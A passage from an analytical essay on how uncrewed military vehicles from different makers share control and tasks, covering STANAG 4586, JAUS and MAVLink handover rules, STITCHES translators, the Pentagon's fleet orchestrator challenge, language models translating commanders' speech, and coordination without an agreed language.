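Leaving behaviour to the builders doesn't restrict a standard to steering commands. NATO's draft includes messages for a more autonomous aircraft, which work as follows:

1. The control station sends a set of activities, each with its own number.
2. It sends constraints on them, for instance that an activity must take place after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9.
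3. It signals that it has sent everything.
4. The aircraft answers each constraint, and gives estimated times for the activities it will carry out.
5. If conditions change during the flight, the aircraft sends new answers for whatever has changed.

The station can also define areas, including zones the aircraft must keep out of, corridors it must stay in, and places where it may not collect data or emit signals. An area is a polygon with three to sixteen corners, an altitude range, and a start and end time. If an area makes an activity impossible, the aircraft reports the area's number.

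This format can easily handle the village on the far bank. If the commander assigns an activity that requires flying over it, the aircraft can identify the closed zone as the obstacle. As in the Linköping scheme, the commander learns of the conflict while he can still change the plan, which is more helpful than an order that passes every check on the ground and then fails in the air.

But "unless the commander permits entry" is harder to express, because the area message has fields for a boundary and a period but none for the person who may grant an exception. The commander can delete the zone or change its hours, which would have the same effect while his link works. A maker could also define a special type of area, but another maker's station would not be able to interpret it.

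These messages pass between a control station and a vehicle. They don't require the robot to tell the surviving aircraft that its neighbour has crashed, or require that aircraft to take over the northern road.

### Levels of control and the right to override

STANAG 4586 divides control into parts. NATO's draft defines five levels of interoperability, the degrees to which a station can use another force's aircraft:

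- **Level 1:** it receives the aircraft's sensor data through another system.
- **Level 2:** it receives the data directly from the aircraft.
- **Level 3:** it controls or monitors a payload, such as a camera.
- **Level 4:** it controls or monitors the aircraft in flight, but not its launch and recovery.
- **Level 5:** it controls or monitors launch and recovery.

The levels are independent, so a station that flies the aircraft doesn't automatically control the camera. The second commander could receive control of only the camera while the first keeps flying the aircraft. This might suit both if the convoy is on the southern road. But if the camera has to turn away to find the convoy, nobody is watching the road, even though the first commander still controls the aircraft.

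A station asks for control by sending Message 1. The main fields specify the requested level, whether the station wants to monitor or control, and the payload, if any. Another field marks the message as an ordinary request, an override, a release, or a broadcast to find out what is available. The vehicle replies with Message 2, which specifies the access it has granted. Further messages coordinate the change of data link and report on the handover.

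If another station already has control, the vehicle must refuse an ordinary request for control. It accepts an override unless the current controller is also asserting an override. Whoever controls the aircraft can also take back a payload lent to another station, such as a camera, by requesting it.

The rules are easy to implement, but they don't determine who should have the right to override. The second commander's station can claim that right by using the "override" field, and the message has no field for his reasons. Each station and vehicle has an identifying number made up of a country code, a component type and a serial number. The number identifies the station that sent the message, but not whether the officer using it has troops under fire. Armies have to settle who may override separately, for instance by deciding in advance which stations may send an override.

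### Priority codes in JAUS

SAE International's *AS5710 JAUS Core Service Set* lists seven basic services, including finding other machines and setting their clocks. One of them, Access Control, gives one controller at a time exclusive use of a function. JAUS ranks controllers by number, and a controller with more authority can take over.

A station requests control of a vehicle by sending a RequestControl message. According to OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019), part of a reference for software developers, the message's only field is a one-byte authority code with values from 0 to 255. Once a station has control, the vehicle ignores commands from anyone else without higher authority.

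The service also specifies what must happen next in each case, in a table of states and transitions. OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* sets out these rules:

- If nobody controls the vehicle, it accepts a request with a code at least as high as its default.
- If someone controls it, it accepts another station only if that station's code is higher than the current one. In a tie, the current controller stays.
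- The controller renews its hold by repeating its request, which restarts a timer. When the timer runs out, the vehicle releases itself from control.
- A controller that loses or gives up control receives a message called RejectControl.

This is the best evidence that a message standard can define meaning as well as format. If two makers implement the table correctly, their systems will give the same answers to the same sequence of requests. A tester can check the systems by sending messages and reading the replies, which is much harder with definitions based on mental states. On the narrow question of who controls the vehicle, JAUS arguably gives a buyer more assurance than a richer theory would.

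### The second commander's request, message by message

Suppose the surviving aircraft uses JAUS. In this example, its default code is 50, its commander's is 120 and the second commander's is 90. The numbers are invented, but the sequence follows the state table:

1. Before the flight, the commander's station sends `RequestControl` with code 120. The aircraft replies with `ConfirmControl`, marked as accepted, and starts its timer.
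2. The station repeats the request at intervals, and the aircraft restarts the timer each time.
3. The commander's link drops. The second commander's station sends `RequestControl` with code 90. The aircraft replies with `ConfirmControl`, marked as insufficient authority.
4. The timer runs out. The aircraft sends `RejectControl` to the commander's station, which can't receive it. The aircraft's authority value returns to 50.
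5. The second commander's station sends the same request again. Since 90 is higher than the default, the aircraft accepts it. It will now carry out his commands and refuse control to any other station with a code of 90 or less.
6. The link returns, and the commander's station sends `RequestControl` with code 120. The aircraft accepts and sends `RejectControl` to the second commander's station, possibly while his convoy is under attack.

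The second commander made the same request in steps 3 and 5, with the same rank and the same need. The aircraft refused it in step 3 and accepted it in step 5 because a timer had run out in between. If his code had been 150, the aircraft would have accepted the request in step 3.

Without the timer, a vehicle whose controller had been destroyed would keep refusing everyone with a lower code, and a force might lose a useful aircraft. A longer timer better protects an absent commander's control, but it also makes others wait longer to take over the aircraft. The engineer who sets the timer is deciding who has authority when the link is lost, even if the engineer thinks of the setting as a technical matter.

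The last step shows a different weakness. The returning commander may not know about the convoy, because the aircraft's replies deal only with control. His station can query who has control before taking over, and a careful commander would then call the other officer, but the protocol doesn't require him to.

OpenJAUS's *EnhancedAccessControl* extension gives people more time to decide on a handoff. A station can request one, and the vehicle queues the request. The answer can be yes, no or wait, and the station can withdraw its request. This would help two commanders who are both in contact with the aircraft, but if the decision belongs to the absent commander, his answer can't arrive until the link returns.

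### Small drones and cooperative pilots

MAVLink began with a simpler arrangement. In its older messages, a ground station requests or releases control of a drone and supplies a passkey of up to 25 characters. The drone accepts the request, or refuses it because the key is wrong, the drone doesn't support the encryption method, or someone else already has control. The messages don't rank one valid user above another.

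Developers have since added a way to transfer control between ground stations. The controlling station sets whether the drone grants takeover requests automatically. If takeovers are not automatic, the drone rejects the request and notifies the controlling station, whose pilot can then release control or allow the takeover. The drone also broadcasts which station is in control, normally about once a second.

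Davidsastresas (2025), a developer who added these messages to the ground-station program QGroundControl, pointed out that they don't provide security. They rely on all the operators being in contact and working together. That is a sensible assumption for a survey team with two pilots in the same field, but it fails in the river mission as soon as the link drops, because the drone would refuse the second commander and notify a station it can't reach.

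The developers have also had to work out what being in control includes. The protocol's draft text would have a controlled drone reject commands from other stations. In *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026), one primary station has exclusive manual control, but secondary stations can still send commands and missions. Another developer, peterbarker, doubted in *development.xml* that the new messages were fit for purpose. He agreed that only one station at a time should stream position commands to a drone, but wasn't sure that this rule belonged in the same change. Such discussions are normal in open software, and they show that even a basic word like "control" can acquire two meanings before an army uses a protocol.

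The three standards would treat the second commander differently while the first is out of contact:

| Standard | Reply to the second commander |
|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Refuses a request; accepts an override unless the current controller is also asserting one |
| JAUS | Refuses an equal or lower code until the timer runs out, then accepts any code at or above the default |
| MAVLink, newer messages | Accepts if the commander allowed takeovers; otherwise refuses and notifies his station |

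Under STANAG 4586, control also ends when the controlling station breaks the connection. The rule in NATO's draft doesn't specify whether a jammed radio counts as breaking it.

### What a priority number can't express

All three standards determine whose commands take effect, not who is permitted to give them. They also leave important parts of the second commander's claim out of the messages exchanged.

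His request in JAUS doesn't include a purpose. Standing orders might let him take the aircraft only while his troops are under fire, but a code of 150 gives him the same priority after the shooting stops. If his code is 90, he has too little priority to take it even when his troops are in danger. JAUS lets the current controller change its code, so the controlling station could lower it once the danger has passed. The aircraft still wouldn't receive the reason for the change or an instruction to return to the roads.

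The code also can't limit what he does with the aircraft. A commander might lend it for the convoy on condition that it stays out of the village. STANAG 4586 can express the closed zone, but in a separate message from the one that grants control. NATO's draft gives each zone a number so that a station can modify or delete it, and the description of the message doesn't limit this to the station that created the zone. A second controller might therefore remove the restriction without realising that it was a condition of the loan. Armies could forbid this in their procedures. They could also have the aircraft check who created each zone, but every maker would need to implement the same check.

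The standards only partly cover how long control lasts. A JAUS controller loses control when it stops sending messages, rather than when its task is finished. A commander who lends an aircraft for an hour has no field for that time limit. In STANAG 4586, an area has an end time, but the message that grants control does not. People can agree on a time by voice, and often will, but the aircraft can't enforce a limit it hasn't received.

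The aircraft still has duties after a handover, but no action in the JAUS exchange's state table requires it to tell the robot that it has left the southern road, or to tell the returning commander that the roads went unwatched. RejectControl has a single field, and OpenJAUS's *RejectControl* gives it only two values: control has been released, or the vehicle couldn't process a request to release it. The joint-goal approach is much better here because it requires the aircraft to report that the old plan has become impossible.

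Supporters of message standards can reasonably reply that they could add fields for a task, an expiry time and a list of stations to notify without adopting a logic of belief or obligation. These fields would cover most of what the second commander needs. But each one requires a rule about what the vehicle must do with it. For example, if the expiry time passes while the aircraft is over the convoy, it could return to the roads, wait for orders or fly home. With enough of these rules, the message standard would in effect define authority and obligation. Armies might still find the rules easier to agree on one at a time, as the need arises, than all at once in a formal language.

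### Adoption by late 2026

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, are a prominent test of the layered approach. The Air Force has used autonomy software from Collins Aerospace on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44A, which is good evidence that one company's software can fly another company's aircraft. These pairings don't show whether two aircraft with different software will agree on which of them takes over a lost aircraft's task, because a standard interface between software and airframe doesn't address that.

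The US Army, which has longer experience, maintains interoperability profiles that specify how its aircraft should apply wider standards. According to the Army, the older set covers its uncrewed aircraft from about 2006 to 2024 and includes commands based on STANAG 4586, along with private messages for the Army's own needs. A newer set adds collaborative and autonomous behaviours, and a more robust handover process that lets one controller work with many vehicles at once.

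That addition suggests that the Army found the earlier handover process too limited for teams. According to the U.S. Army, more than 650 people from over 100 organisations take part in the group that maintains the profiles, and companies can use the Army's test tools to check their products during development. Such a group is probably better able than a single laboratory to keep many suppliers using one interface. But only eligible recipients can get the specifications, so outsiders can't judge how far the new teaming messages define duties between vehicles.

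In 2026 the Army also began a wider effort to get weapons to exchange data. According to Investor.bg, relaying a Bloomberg report, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll brought major contractors together after a trip to Germany, where he saw how often the Army's systems work in isolation. Ukrainian officers he met already used an open-architecture system. The Army asked companies including Lockheed Martin, RTX, Palantir and Anduril to come to Fort Carson in Colorado and open their systems to each other. It had more than 50 weapons ready for the first stage, which focused on air defence, drones and missiles.

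The Army has traditionally bought closed systems and then paid engineers to connect them one by one. A common interface would reduce that cost even if it never helped two drones share a task. The plan to use Lattice, Anduril's command and control software, as the "validator" of whether the connections worked is less reassuring, because Anduril was also a participant. A successful connection to Lattice shows only that a weapon can exchange data with Lattice, so someone would still have to test whether the weapon works equally well with a competitor's software.

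The United States also planned to use its purchasing power to standardise data in counter-drone systems. In *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies*, Collins (2026) reported in March that the American and British defence ministries had signed a declaration of intent to establish common data standards. The American task force behind it planned to require every system entering its marketplace, which already listed over 1,600 systems and components, to meet the new standard. Driscoll planned to extend the effort to five more nations.

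This is close to what Yamada and Schaefer recommended, because a supplier that ignores the standard loses access to customers. The declaration of intent is still an early step, and it concerns data. If a British radar and an American one report the same drone in a common format, a commander can see that it is one target instead of two. The two forces still have to decide whose weapon should engage it and who may call off the shot.

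## Independently built systems joined by translating and orchestrating software

A common data standard helps only with systems whose makers adopt it, and armed forces own many that are too old or too closed to change. Some engineers therefore favor letting builders design their systems separately and connecting them afterwards with software.

### The case for connecting systems afterwards

Fortunato (2016) argued in *STITCHES*, a presentation of research for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that the need for weapons to last a long time leaves the armed forces with outdated designs. Planners write requirements for 30 years ahead, and suppliers try to meet them with the technology they have. The armed forces end up with the best design that 20- to 30-year-old technology allows, and updating it is slow and expensive.

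An open standard lets a force replace one part at a time, but Fortunato thought the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. Agreeing on a standard takes enormous effort, and a format that has to work for everyone isn't ideal for any particular application. The format is then hard to change as technology changes. Building in extra flexibility makes the standard more complicated, and its designers still can't anticipate the next invention. Fortunato asked whether systems could work together without a common interface.

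Operation Jailbreak, an Army event at Fort Carson, suggests that finished systems can be connected quickly. In *Operation Jailbreak and What Comes Next for Defense Integration*, Bowman (2026) described how engineers at the drone maker AV linked their control software to an Army command system in four days, which let the Army system monitor AV's equipment and give it high-level commands. Bowman is AV's chief technology officer and has an interest in presenting the company as easy to work with, but he still concluded that armies shouldn't have to keep building such links and that suppliers should publish complete interfaces from the start. Four days is a fair estimate for a product that already has open interfaces, but connecting one with closed interfaces would probably take longer.

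### Translators composed along a graph

Fortunato's software, STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems), lets each system keep its own messages. It stores known conversions in a graph, a network of points joined by links. Each point is a message or a field within a message, such as a time or a position. Each link is a rule for converting one into another. Engineers use it as follows:

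1. The engineer responsible for a system describes its messages in the graph. This requires no agreement with anyone.
2. That engineer and the engineer of one other system agree on how to convert between their fields, and add the links.
3. A mission designer lists the systems a mission needs and which of them must send messages to which.
4. The software searches the graph for a chain of links from each source message to its destination.
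5. A compiler combines the chain into one translator and generates the program code for that connection.

Fortunato estimated that the first two steps take days for each version of a system, and the rest take hours for each new combination.

His example has a sensor, a tracker and a display that measure time from different starting points. Engineers have written conversions between the sensor and each of the other two, but none from the tracker to the display. The software builds the missing one:

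```
sensor time    =  tracker time + 17
display time   =  sensor time − 36

display time   =  (tracker time + 17) − 36
               =  tracker time − 19
```

A track that the tracker stamps 1,000 reaches the display as 981. The sensor doesn't have to be switched on, or even be part of the mission, because the software uses only the sensor's definition of time.

Translation adds little delay, but it can sharply reduce a connection's data rate. In Fortunato's measurements on an ordinary workstation, converting every field of a radar message added about a millisecond or less of delay, while the data rate fell from about 3,000 megabits per second to less than 1,000. The test left out the radio network and ran with security checks turned off.

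### Counting the links for ten systems

If engineers write a translator for every pair of n systems, they need n(n − 1)/2 translators, or 45 for ten systems. With a hub, meaning one standard format that every system converts to and from, they need ten. With a graph, in which a message can pass through several translators in turn, they need at least n − 1, or nine.

| Method | Two-way translators for n systems | For ten | Added by an eleventh | Conversions per message, for ten |
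|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Hub | n | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Chained graph | n − 1 or more | 9 or more | 1 or more | 1 to 9 |

Each two-way translator consists of two one-way rules, so the totals are 90, 20 and 18 rules. Fortunato gives these totals as roughly N², N and N.

The graph therefore needs almost as many translators as a hub. Its advantage is that only two makers have to agree on each link, and a change affects only the links that use the changed field. With a hub, all ten makers must accept one format, and a change to that format can affect all ten translators.

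The disadvantage is that some messages must pass through long chains of translators. If the ten systems form a line, a message from one end to the other is converted nine times, and the average across all pairs is 3.7. Adding a translator between the two end systems forms a ring and cuts the maximum to five conversions. A force that uses this method should add direct links between systems that often work together but are connected only by long chains.

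### What a chain can lose

A chain of conversions preserves only the information that every step preserves. In Fortunato's presentation, an upgraded radar produces a more detailed signature of each target. Engineers can connect it to older equipment by converting its new message into the old one, but the old message has no field for the signature. If an upgraded tracker receives the radar's data through the old format, it gets no signatures, even though it could use them. Engineers can fix this by linking the radar's new message directly to the tracker's, but someone first has to notice that this link is missing.

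This kind of loss is serious for orders. In the river mission, suppose the commander's system marks the village as closed unless he permits entry. An intermediate format, like the area message in NATO's draft standard, has closed zones but no field for exceptions. The aircraft's format has such a field, but the chain of translations leaves it empty. One maker might treat an empty field as "no exceptions", which is the safer reading. Another might treat it as "any controller may permit entry", and the second commander could then send the aircraft over the village.

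The engineers on each link may have done their work correctly. The first pair agreed that a closed zone was the nearest equivalent, and the second pair converted closed zones accurately. Nobody compared the first format with the last, because the method saves work by not requiring that comparison.

STITCHES has a partial defence: engineers can attach conditions to a field, such as a permitted range of values, and the software can check them while the system runs. It suppresses any message that fails. This is sensible for a faulty sensor reading, but if the robot's report of the crash fails a check, the surviving aircraft never receives it. Engineers also can't write conditions for differences in meaning they haven't noticed.

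Several flight tests support the narrower claim that the translators work. C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming* (2018) described a test in which Lockheed Martin and DARPA passed data between a ground station and several aircraft. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) reported that STITCHES played a critical role in a week-long Air Force demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool* reported that an Air Force unit, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, then adopted the software. Airforce Technology reported that the wing flew it at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. These accounts come largely from the organisations that built or adopted the software. They are reasonable evidence that old and new equipment can exchange data, which is a smaller achievement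 than dividing a task among them.

STITCHES can keep a backup arrangement ready, so that a second radar feeds the tracker when the first one fails, but it doesn't work out when to switch. Fortunato called that decision a hard problem outside the project and left it to a user or to separate mission software.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

An orchestrator is mission software of this kind. Unlike the tasking and coordinating agents in the 2004 prototype, it has to assign and reassign work among vehicles whose makers did not design them to work together.

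On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that can command a whole fleet and work with any maker's vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The software must accept instructions by voice, text or touch. According to NextGen Defense, it must also combine data from across the fleet and stay within limits that the operator sets.

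Companies had until 25 January to apply, and none could join later. The challenge proceeds in sprints of increasing difficulty. A company that doesn't complete a sprint is eliminated, and one that performs well can move straight to a contract. Five phases were planned over six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The first was to involve only software, and later ones real vehicles. In the Pentagon's plan, the last phases covered sharing information about targets and then the whole course of an attack, "launch to termination".

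In some ways this is a better test than the one Soar Technology ran, because several companies face the same tasks and can fail them. ExecutiveGov reported that the evaluators used live tests and assessed whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could connect different kinds of vehicle.

The results are still unpublished. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported a 19 November announcement that the programme had "advanced" and that results would follow when the challenge is complete. The planned six months had passed by the date of the announcement, which didn't name a winner or give the number of companies left, the number of vehicles one person controlled, or how often an order went wrong. The announcement is evidence that the Pentagon still wants an orchestrator, but it doesn't show that any entry works.

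In August NODA AI (2026) announced a $100 million Pentagon contract to expand the use of its orchestrator. The sum equals the challenge's prize fund, but the company didn't connect the two in its release.

### A language model between the commander and the planner

The challenge's entrants did not all use language models for the same job. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report that relied mostly on unnamed sources, described a bid led by the contractor Applied Intuition in which an open-source OpenAI model would turn the commander's speech into digital instructions. Applied Intuition would supply the interface and some of the commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI's software would direct the drones. OpenAI's model would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority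 over targets. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the whole project.

Several people told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate, not control the drones' behaviour. This makes engineering sense because, if the model can only produce instructions from a fixed list, the planning software can reject anything it doesn't recognise, including commands the model invents, and any task that no vehicle can perform.

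A valid instruction that the commander didn't intend is more dangerous. Suppose he says, "Watch both roads, and keep out of the village unless I clear it." A model might produce this:

```
patrol(south_aircraft, [north_road, south_road], max_gap = 30 min)
avoid(village, exception = commander)
```

He never mentioned 30 minutes. The model or a software default supplied that figure, which determines whether the task is feasible. If the model leaves out the second line, the remaining instruction is still valid, so the planner would not reject it. The aircraft can then take the short route over the village. A model that "only translates" can therefore still make decisions with serious consequences by adding or losing details.

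The Pentagon's simplest sample command, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", leaves little for the model to fill in. (USVs are uncrewed boats.) Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* quoted a harder one, telling a vehicle to shadow a ship at 20 kilometres and avoid radar exposure. If the ship's radar reaches further than 20 kilometres, the vehicle can't do both. The translation must keep both requirements so that the planner can detect the conflict and prompt the commander to choose which matters more.

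The Pentagon has published no error rates from the challenge. A single accuracy figure would be hard to interpret because it would give equal weight to a misheard place name, which the planner may detect, and a lost prohibition, which it can't. A useful test would score each condition in an order separately and compare the finished mission with what the officer meant.

Small error rates compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speech recognition gets 98% of orders right and the model translates 97% of those correctly. Then about 95% of orders (0.98 × 0.97) come through correctly, and about one in 20 is wrong. If the errors are independent, a commander who gives 30 orders in a night has about a 22% chance that all of them are right. If he reads each order back and catches nine errors in ten, the chance rises to about 86%.

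Reading back works only if the software produces the text from the finished instructions. A model that only rephrases the commander's sentence could repeat the village rule correctly after leaving it out of the mission. The read-back is also another translation, which can contain its own mistakes. The Naval Postgraduate School group's rule that a vehicle must run the exact order a person approved would avoid this extra translation.

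### Plain language as the common language

Ordinary speech may already be the common language that Wood and colleagues wanted, if software can understand it. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the challenge began, wanted people to command machines as they command each other, in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". No committee has to design this language, and officers need no training in it. It can express a purpose, an exception or a condition on a loan, for which the message standards often have no field. Machines could also use it with each other, since a model in each vehicle could read reports from teammates built by any company.

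Plain language has the same weakness as a shared format, because models from two makers can both accept the sentence "watch the road" and produce different patrols. Even the same model may produce different instructions from that sentence on different days.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (*Position*, July 2026) argue that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, and that better models won't change this. They reason that people save words by leaving things out. Sometimes people omit a detail because any choice will do. At other times they care about the detail and rely on the listener to infer what they want or use good judgement, so a wrong guess is a failure. Commander's intent contains both kinds of omission, and the wording often doesn't show which is which.

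A formal description has to state every detail, including those the speaker doesn't care about, so its length doesn't depend on how particular the speaker is. A description in English starts short and gets longer with each requirement. It also costs extra because English has to cover every subject, and so isn't efficient for a specialised one. Wagner and colleagues write this as follows, measuring length in bits:

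```
English:      L_NL      ≥  σ + Δ
formal:       L_formal  =  H + R
crossover:    σ*        =  H + R − Δ
```

Here σ is the amount of information the result must carry about what the speaker had in mind. It is zero if any result will do, and H if only one result is acceptable. R is the formal language's redundancy, and Δ is the extra length from using a general language for a special subject. English can be shorter than the formal language only when σ is below the crossover σ*.

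If a mission has H = 40, R = 10 and Δ = 20 (invented figures), the formal order takes 50 bits and the crossover is at 30. A commander who cares about 15 bits of detail could in principle manage with 35 bits of English. If he cares about 35 bits of detail, he needs at least 55 bits of English, so the formal order is shorter.

The pattern appeared in earlier research on the image generator Midjourney's users, whose prompts grew longer and more complex as they tried to get the picture they wanted. The paper also discusses programming, music and text, but not military orders. A good military parallel is the exact boundary of the village, which is much easier to draw on a map than to describe in a sentence.

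The best answer to the argument is that the theorem is correct but may not often apply to command. Officers already use a specialised English, full of terms such as "phase line", which makes Δ smaller. Military order formats are also wordy, which makes R large. The river order takes over 20 lines in AVCL style, but a commander could say it in three sentences. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that if R is at least as large as Δ, English could be shorter even when every detail matters, and that people have to spend time learning a formal language. However, a spoken order loses much of its advantage if it needs several corrections.

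A commander can also refer to something by name. "Keep out of zone seven" is short and exact if everyone's map already shows zone seven, with its boundary, its hours and the person who may grant an exception. Using names is a strong reply to an argument about length, but it works here only because every machine has the same formal definition of zone seven. If every maker also uses the same definition of "watch", English becomes a convenient way to refer to a formal language.

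The argument also leaves out safety, since a listener may misunderstand a short order and an officer under fire may be unable to write a long formal one. Wagner and colleagues recommend using natural language where the speaker can leave details open and formal language for the rest. For the river mission, the commander could speak the purpose and priorities, draw the closed zone, and select, from a list of officers, who may lift it. The software could then prompt him for the maximum gap instead of supplying one.

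### Where the shared language goes

NODA AI advertises that its orchestrator requires no changes to any maker's hardware or software. This is attractive to a force that has already bought its vehicles. The makers don't have to agree on anything, so a shared language seems unnecessary at first.

The shared language has moved inside the orchestrator. To compare two aircraft for the task of watching a road, the software needs a common description of what each can do. To assign the task to either one, it needs a single definition of watching that it can convert into both makers' commands. NODA AI's release describes software that understands capabilities and limitations across mixed fleets, and any such software needs these definitions. This is the hub arrangement counted earlier, with about ten translators for ten makers, except that one company writes the common format and can change it without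 asking anyone.

Having one team decide what "watch" means is probably better for consistency than leaving it to a committee, because the team can correct the definition everywhere when it proves wrong. It can also set a single rule for the whole fleet that a closed zone takes priority over an order to watch. Each type of vehicle still carries out commands in its own way, but the orchestrator's engineers can test each type and allow for the differences.

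The 2004 problem returns, with fewer parties, when there are two orchestrators. The Pentagon expected to make several awards, and allies will buy their own. If the second commander's orchestrator comes from another supplier, the two products need shared rules for deciding whether his message is an order, what happens to the watch on the roads, and who must hear about it.

The problem also returns when the link drops. While the link works, the orchestrator can detect that the northern aircraft has stopped reporting, determine that one aircraft can't cover both roads in time, and prompt the commander to choose what to give up. Once it can't reach the surviving aircraft, that aircraft has only the instructions it already holds and its maker's rules for a lost link. NODA AI claims that its missions continue according to the commander's intent when communications fail, with no hardware on board.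 Its software could do this by loading alternative plans in advance or by reaching one vehicle through another, but the release doesn't explain the method. Loading plans in advance also requires a vehicle that can store them and choose between them.

Unlike a distant orchestrator, a translator could help here. If engineers have installed a conversion between the robot's messages and the aircraft's, the robot can report the crash directly to the aircraft, provided the two are within radio range. But the conversion neither requires the robot to send the report nor gives the aircraft a rule for acting on it.

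Ownership of the connecting software affects who can extend it and how easily a force can change supplier. The American government owns STITCHES, according to AFCEA, so the Air Force can let any contractor extend it. NODA AI says that each new integration increases the value of its contract to every buyer. Each integration also makes changing supplier more expensive, because a competitor would have to rebuild the connections and the definitions behind them. A force that wants to use an orchestrator could require the supplier to publish its definitions of tasks, limits and permissions, and let competitors use them. Those definitions would then be an open common language, originally written by one company.

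## Cooperation without an agreed language

If an enemy jams every radio at the river, neither an orchestrator nor a translator can help the machines. Some researchers think machines can still cooperate in such conditions, or at least without first agreeing on a language.

The case for cooperating without an agreed language is partly practical. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers can't define a protocol in advance for every situation, and couldn't enforce one on agents that belong to different parties. For example, an ally may arrive with aircraft that nobody planned for. Teammates can also coordinate by watching each other, which shows them where each aircraft actually is. This has advantages over relying on messages, which can be false or out of date and can give away the sender.

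### Local rules and marks

In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simple rules could make simulated birds fly as a flock. Each bird reacts only to its neighbours:

```
change in velocity  =  a · (push away from neighbours that are too close)
                    +  b · (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity)
                    +  c · (neighbours' average position − own position)
```

The flock has no leader, and it needs no special rule for losing a member because the others react to whichever members remain. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) describes drone flocks that are also pulled towards a destination. Some also use imaginary neighbours that push the drones back from the edge of their permitted space. A ring of these could keep an aircraft away from the village, although a strong enough pull from the other terms could outweigh the push.

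A similar rule can spread aircraft out. Each one moves to the middle of the stretch that is closer to it than to any neighbour. On a 12-kilometre road, three aircraft settle at kilometres 2, 6 and 10 and watch 4 kilometres each. If the middle one crashes, the others move to kilometres 3 and 9 and watch 6 kilometres each. The aircraft must be able to see each other, but they can close the gap without exchanging messages or representing a joint goal.

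Drones in many flocks get their neighbours' positions by radio. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reported ten drones flying together without a central computer, but they relied on satellite positioning, and the design had to account for limited communication range. The drones in *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020) instead estimated their neighbours' positions and velocities from their own cameras. They flew as a group without colliding or exchanging messages, though the software sometimes missed a drone against a cluttered background. The paper presents these flights as minimal validation.

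Machines can also coordinate through marks in their surroundings, as ants do with scent trails, which biologists call stigmergy. A mark is a message left for later, so its users still need to agree on what it means. Suppose a robot leaves a small lamp on a road it has checked, and the lamp dims by 10% a minute. When the lamp is at a fifth of its original brightness, a vehicle programmed with the correct rate will calculate that it is about 15 minutes old, while a vehicle whose maker assumed 5% a minute will calculate 31 minutes. If the road may go unwatched for at most 30 minutes, the first vehicle will leave it alone and the second will hurry to it.

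### Inferring what a teammate will do

STEAM's pilots watched each other, but they all had the same model of teamwork. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work out how an unfamiliar teammate behaves. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on this problem.

A common method uses a list of teammate types. A type is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "follows the nearest vehicle" or "returns home when fuel is low". The agent then proceeds as follows:

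1. Before the mission, its designers work out a good response to each type.
2. During the mission, it observes what the teammate does.
3. It raises the probability of types that would often behave that way and lowers the others.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected value over all the types.

In symbols, with θ for the type:

```
P(θ | actions)  ∝  P(θ) · P(action 1 | θ) · P(action 2 | θ) · ...

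choose a to maximise   Σ  P(θ | actions) · value(a, θ)
                       θ
```

The teammate doesn't have to help with the inference, or even have a radio. It could be a person, or a machine from any manufacturer.

The list of types is the weak point. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) warns that most such work ignores differences between individuals of the same type. Suppose that every aircraft that turned home in training was low on fuel and did not return that night. The agent learns to take over the road of any aircraft that turns home. If an aircraft then turns home only for a new camera and will be back in ten minutes, the agent identifies its type correctly but still responds badly by taking over its road.

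The method also assumes that teammates intend to help. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists this among the problem's key assumptions, along with no prior coordination and no control over teammates. An enemy drone that imitates a friendly one would violate the assumption of helpful intent.

### Signals learned in joint training

Builders can also let agents develop their own signals by training the team through trial and error and giving every member the same reward. Any action that a teammate can see may then become a signal. For example, two aircraft might learn that rocking the wings means "my road is clear" without an engineer writing that rule.

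Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and build five stacks of cards for a maximum of 25 points. Agents that train together soon find shortcuts. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left, whatever its colour.

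Such a signal is efficient, and an outsider would find it hard to read. Unfortunately, that includes a friendly machine that trained somewhere else.

### Partners that trained apart

Agents that trained apart often cooperate less well than agents that trained together, though they should do about as well if the advocates of cooperation without a language are right. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used a simple game to explain the gap in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9.

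A pair that trains together will settle on a lever that pays 1. Another pair will probably settle on a different one. Strangers who choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1 will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do much better choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

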